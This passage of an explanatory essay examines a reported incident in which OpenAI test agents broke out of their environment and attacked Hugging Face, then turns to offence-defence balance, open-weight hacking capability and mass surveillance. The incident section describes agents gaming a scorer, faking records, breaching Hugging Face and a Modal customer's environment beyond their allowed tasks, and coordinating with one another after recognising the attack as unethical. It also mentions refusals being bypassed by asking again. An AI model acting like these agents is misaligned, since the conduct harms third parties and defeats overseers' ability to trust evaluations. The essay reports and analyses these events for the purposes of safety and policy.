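Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Replacing the store in early July set the agents back only about two days.

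#### What the agents were after

METR could read the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked, and words such as "believed" here refer to that text. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. So they looked for a way to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to find records that showed how the scorer worked.

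OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, in which a scorer would read the records. The agents could have got full marks just by submitting their answers.

Hugging Face also concluded that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It thought the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test's solutions. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, found that they focused more on the scorer than on stolen answers.

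#### What harm they did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed.

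The agents also took over a computing environment rented by a customer of another company, Modal, and used it to prepare the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models also compromised some of its own research systems. None of these accounts mentions anyone being hurt.

The attack mostly ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents suddenly stopped. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down but could not find out what, so it is unclear whether anyone was trying to stop the attack. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

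### Malice, error or neither

OpenAI said its models had not acted with malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings fit this, since the agents were working toward a passing score and harming Hugging Face would not have helped them get one.

The agents may not have wanted to hurt anybody, but METR reported in August that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the others. Fortune had written in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR's account is better supported because it draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning.

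OpenAI mistakenly gave agents impossible tasks, failed to isolate them and restarted its tests too soon. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. These errors do not explain why the agents were willing to attack another company to pass a test. METR's inquiry did not cover how that willingness arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine both questions.

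METR's account has another weakness. The records were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Their report may therefore make the agents look better or more organised than they were.

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. If a test of hacking skill reaches real computers by mistake, an agent can break into a company while doing what it was told. That would be closer to an accident than the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents' instructions ruled out what they did. However, METR notes reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards during other incidents, so the behaviour of OpenAI's agents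 in July was not unique.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Calling it a major warning shot seems fair, but the suggestion that it could be the last is a prediction about future models, which these events cannot confirm.

### What restrains people, and whether it restrains agents

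#### Punishment

The threat of punishment deters people who have something to lose. The agents responded to the threat of failing their tests. One deleted an experiment that might have revealed more about the scorer, because it could have spoiled the agent's own result. But the agents still cheated, and the threat led them to look for ways to hide it. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the records, all of them apparently small trials.

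Agents that had already seen an answer believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Other agents pressed them to try experiments that might help the group but could end their own runs, and some agreed. One concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The threat of a failing score couldn't deter these agents, just as the threat of prison can't deter a suicide attacker.

AI systems could be easier to reform than criminals, because a developer can retrain a model and test the result thousands of times. This would not hold if the model learned to behave well only when it was being tested.

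#### Food, money and colleagues

An AI agent needs computers and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services just to analyse the records. OpenAI paid to run the agents in the attack, but an independent group of agents would need its own source of computing power. It could earn money to buy computing power, or steal computing power, as the agents did when they took over the environment rented from Modal.

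Needing help from others restrains AI agents much less than it restrains people. A human plotter has to approach people who may refuse or inform on him. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. At least one refused after recognising that another agent's actions were malicious.

Such agreement is less surprising among copies of the same AI model. Suppose 1 per cent of people would join a crime. Among 700 strangers, about seven would join, and the other 693 could report them. Now suppose 1 per cent of AI models would join, and somebody runs 700 identical copies of a model picked at random. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies joins and a 1 per cent chance that they all do, which would leave none to object. The average is seven in both cases, but the 700 strangers would almost certainly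 never all join. Real copies behave less uniformly than this, because they have different tasks and read different messages.

#### A body that can be locked up

The police can't lock up an AI model, but its developer can stop it more thoroughly than prison stops a person. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. If no other copies exist, that stops every agent based on the model at once.

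The analogy with dangerous people understates a developer's control over a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but overstates anyone's control over an open-weight or stolen model, because nobody can find and delete every copy. Even a developer with full control has to notice the problem before acting, and OpenAI's agents were still breaking into its systems after Hugging Face had locked them out.

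#### Slow reproduction

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days, whereas a new human accomplice takes many years to grow up and learn a skill. About ten hours after the main message board appeared, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted methods that the first wave had developed. Shutting down individual agents therefore achieves little if their notes survive and somebody keeps starting new agents, although computing power still limits how many can run.

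#### A person the law can identify

Courts can fine, imprison or ban a person, and they can fine or dissolve a company. An AI agent has no money to pay a fine and no legal standing to be sued, so the law has to act on the people and companies behind it. This is an effective restraint when the developer can be identified and has a lot to lose.

Identifying the developer can take time. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July, and could then bring in outside investigators and turn the model off. If an agent ran on stolen computers and used a model that anyone could have downloaded, there might be nobody whom the victim could sue or who could stop the agent.

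## Whether defences keep pace, and what they cost

AI also helps people trying to stop attacks. Who gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. If an invader has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

### When both sides get stronger

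That ratio can change as both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that extra resources often help the attacker at first and the defender later. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go round it. Doubling its length to cover the whole border therefore more than doubles its value.

They apply the same idea to software. Imagine a program with ten security flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender both search, and each finds some of the flaws at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, then on average

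Usable flaws = A × (10 − D) / 10

The table shows what happens if both sides get better at the same rate.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Until each side has found five flaws, better searching by both helps the attacker. After that it helps the defender, who has few flaws left to find. AI tools that find flaws for both sides could therefore make software less safe for a while and then much safer.

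The table is less reassuring if an attacker needs only one flaw to get in. When each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the defender has missed only one, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has found it. The attacker had the same chance of having a usable flaw when each side had found just one. The defender therefore gains very little until it has found almost all the flaws.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. Programmers add flaws all the time, which helps attackers. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps defenders.

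Some defences never reach a point where increasing both sides' resources favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship firing missiles at incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, one missile in ten gets through. Increasing the number of missiles on each side from ten to 100 therefore raises the expected number of hits on the ship from one to ten. They think defence against drone swarms might eventually work better, because defending drones can hover around a target and each can stop several attackers, but they are far from sure.

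Police work is probably more like missile defence than software repair, because a software flaw only has to be fixed once, while the police could fail to stop any new plot. If AI doubled both the number of plots and the number the police could investigate, and the police still stopped nine in ten, twice as many attacks would succeed.

### The case that defences adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the AI model. Whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a thief after passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the email. For biological weapons,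 Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where an attacker has to buy materials.

The essay also points out that defenders can use AI to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. A model that refused all such work would be no help to defenders, while determined attackers could train their own models. The essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address an arms race between states.

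*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some historical support for this view. It notes that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and delivered fixes faster. Programs that find flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and they have come to be used mainly for defence.

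Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful. For a time attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They accept that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Attackers can also move fast, they acknowledge, because criminals don't have to reorganise their work around a new technology, which may take a company years.

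Their argument is weaker for biology. They say that whatever protects against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. This is true of the kind of defence needed but not the amount, because a control that stops nine in ten attempts lets through ten times as many if attempts increase tenfold. Societies also learned to deal with computer worms through repeated outbreaks, and nobody would want to learn that way from engineered epidemics.

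### Attacks that outrun the response

Defences that work can still arrive too late. The automated system that Google discovered used published software fixes to attack sites that had not yet installed them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that a freely available model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

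In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, says that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

An epidemic can be worse, because it grows while defenders are working. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries began mass vaccination that December. Several governments now want to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days. If ten people caught a new disease and the number of infections doubled every week, about 200,000 people would have caught it after 100 days. Another 100 days at the same pace would bring the total to about 4 billion, though immunity and people staying at home would slow the spread well before then.

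Good masks and clean indoor air can protect people before there is a vaccine. They work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified, so governments can prepare them in advance. They would slow an epidemic even if they didn't stop it. If they stretched the doubling time from one week to two, ten cases would become about 1,400 in 100 days instead of 200,000.

### How long a head start lasts

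AI companies have started giving some defenders early access to their models that are best at hacking. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for finding and fixing software flaws, which the company gave first to selected security teams.

The early access helps only if defenders use the time to find the flaws, write fixes, check that the fixes don't break anything and deliver them to users. Users then have to install the fixes, which can be slow in a hospital that can't easily switch off its machines.

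There is some evidence about the first of these tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study of 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese companies, which could not use Mythos, but only about 40 per cent more than 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, so they may have been unusually good at finding flaws anyway. The study also didn't measure how many users installed the fixes.

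Early access loses much of its value once anyone can download a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* that downloadable models trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the lag at four months for the period since January 2026. Both figures are for general ability.

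The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The newest estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with closed models and finds a gap of 6 to 7 months. It uses different tests from AISI's, so it doesn't show that the gap has started growing again.

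When open-weight models lag closed ones by months, the difference in ability can be large or small. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In later tests by the company Vals, reported by Mediafax, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of its objectives in simulated company networks, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

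A few extra months can matter a great deal. Suppose software companies need two months to find and fix a set of flaws, and half of the users still unprotected install the fixes each month after that. With a four-month lead, a quarter of users are still unprotected when attackers get a similar model. With a seven-month lead, 3 per cent are.

Defenders can't count on having that long. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Someone who stole a closed model's parameters could also end the closed models' lead in a day.

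Finding so many flaws also creates a lot of work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that October and reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert sees their efforts as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

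### Safeguards after an open-weight model catches up

Monitoring and bans don't work on an open-weight model. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but users can usually undo that training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The safeguards on closed models remain useful because they deny attackers the best tools. If an open-weight model can do 73 per cent of a job and a closed one can do 81 per cent, the safeguards deny attackers the extra 8 percentage points. That gap is largest just after a big advance and shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

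Safeguards also stop people who won't go to much trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals make misuse harder for casual attackers. Setting up an open-weight model takes some skill, or at least a willingness to learn, and many violent people act on impulse. Even when a less restricted chatbot exists, others will keep using a familiar one, whose developer then has a chance to notice them and tell the police. This protection may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models within a year.

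Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training a model. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge much better than models with other safeguards did, but it could still use such information when somebody supplied it in a prompt. The method is harder to apply to hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write secure software.

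Open-weight models help defenders too. In July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web. A ban on open-weight models would have denied Hugging Face that tool. But as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for hacking risk reportedly left out open-weight models.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks none of these measures would be enough if a weapon of mass destruction became very easy to make. Governments would then need what he calls preventive policing, watching people closely enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack.

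Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and may question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

AI would make this affordable by replacing most of the human watchers. If one officer could watch ten people at once, watching 8 billion people around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 2.4 billion officers, almost a third of humanity. If AI passed only one in every 10,000 hours of recordings to a human, and each officer reviewed one recording at a time, it would take 2.4 million officers. That is slightly more than the number of active members in China's armed forces, the largest in the world, at about 2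 million.

### One plotter in a million

Cost is only part of the problem with surveillance, because its operators also have to decide who is dangerous. At Bostrom's rate of one undeterrable person in a million, 8 billion people would include 8,000 plotters.

A detector that is right about 99.9 per cent of plotters and 99.9 per cent of everyone else would catch 7,992 of the 8,000 plotters, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be a plotter.

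The table shows how many innocent people the detector would flag at other false-alarm rates, if it still caught 99.9 per cent of plotters.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number worldwide | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people and would require a detector with a tenth of the false alarms.

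Investigating people before locking them up would be fairer. If clearing each suspect took an officer one week, about 160,000 officers could clear all 8 million in a year. But the system would monitor people continuously. If it reassessed everyone each day with the same error rate, it would raise 8 million false alarms a day and flag the average innocent person once every 2.7 years.

A second detector could check the people flagged by the first. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the 8 million innocent suspects to about 8,000 but raise the number of missed plotters from 8 to 16. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related, because both detectors would often flag the same innocent chemistry teacher or crime novelist.

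Even 8 missed plotters might be too many if each could kill a million people.

Nobody could be confident that the detector was 99.9 per cent accurate. Known mass killers are few, and people who would use a weapon that doesn't exist yet have left no record to train it on. Plotters would also learn which signs it detected and change their behaviour.

### The danger from the watchers

A system that can find anyone preparing an attack can also find anyone preparing to oppose the government. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. He discusses these dangers only briefly and says he isn't judging whether the system would be worth having overall.

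The danger is especially serious because the restraints on rulers depend on people being able to talk privately. Bangladesh's generals met before deciding that their troops would not fire on civilians. If they had been wearing tags, Hasina could have known about the meeting before it ended and had them arrested. Journalists' sources and opposition politicians would be just as exposed.

Bostrom's design includes AI and human supervisors to stop officers from abusing the system. They could catch an officer who spied on a former girlfriend, but would do less to stop a ruler who controlled them and could redefine what counted as suspicious. Because AI would do most of the watching, there would also be far fewer people who could refuse to take part.

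Suppose the system removed a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophic attack but created a 1 per cent yearly risk that a tyrant would take control of it. Over a century, it would remove a 39 per cent risk of a catastrophic attack and create a 63 per cent risk of tyranny. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought tyranny much less bad than mass death might still accept the system. But a tyranny with perfect surveillance could last a very long time and might commit massacres of its own.

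Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly off. He argues that a dangerous discovery might spread within days, too quickly to build the system in response. Leaving it mostly off would avoid much of the daily intrusion, but a future government could turn it on for its own purposes. The argument about short notice also has no clear limit, because it applies to any danger somebody can imagine.

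### Policing the whole world

Surveillance in one country would not protect it from an epidemic that started in another. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers would also require strong global governance, meaning an authority that could make every state police its people and keep the states themselves from using the weapons. This could be a world government or one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

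States have caused the largest death tolls, so an authority that reliably prevented wars between them would save many lives even if nobody ever invented an easily made weapon of mass destruction. But after decades of effort, the nuclear powers have only partly disarmed, even though everyone understood the danger. Bostrom takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to doubt that states would agree to such an authority, which would demand far more of them than disarmament.

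A world authority would remove restraints that come from having many states. Vladimir Pasechnik could reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme because Britain took him in. Under a single world government, he would have had no other country to defect to. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, it might never let anyone show that there was a better way.

More limited international control works best when there is something physical to control. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors could look for enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since many people know how to build the models and rivals can catch up within months. They are right about models that are already public, but may overstate the case for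 the largest models, which need huge numbers of chips from a few factories.

### Narrower measures

Bostrom also discusses measures that don't involve watching everyone. Laboratories could vet the people who work with dangerous pathogens. A few closely monitored companies could screen orders for DNA and fill them, so that nobody else needed their own DNA synthesis machine. He recommends speeding up protective technologies, such as systems for spotting outbreaks, and slowing down dangerous ones. Even a short delay can help if it means a defence is ready before the weapon it protects against.

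Checking a small group also produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people have access to some dangerous material and ten of them plan to misuse it. The detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would flag about 100 innocent people along with the ten plotters, or ten innocent people for each plotter instead of 1,000. The innocent people would all have chosen a job or a purchase they knew involved checks.

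These measures suit the dangers that exist now, because a biological attacker still needs materials and skills that most people lack. Bostrom is right that they would fail against a weapon made of glass, metal and a battery. But nobody has found such a weapon, and universal surveillance would be dangerous from the day it started.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to spend more on protecting the places attackers might target. This includes using AI to test the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying experts to look for gaps in controls on dangerous materials. They admit governments have done little of this so far. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals takes new laws, a budget and years of cooperation between agencies.
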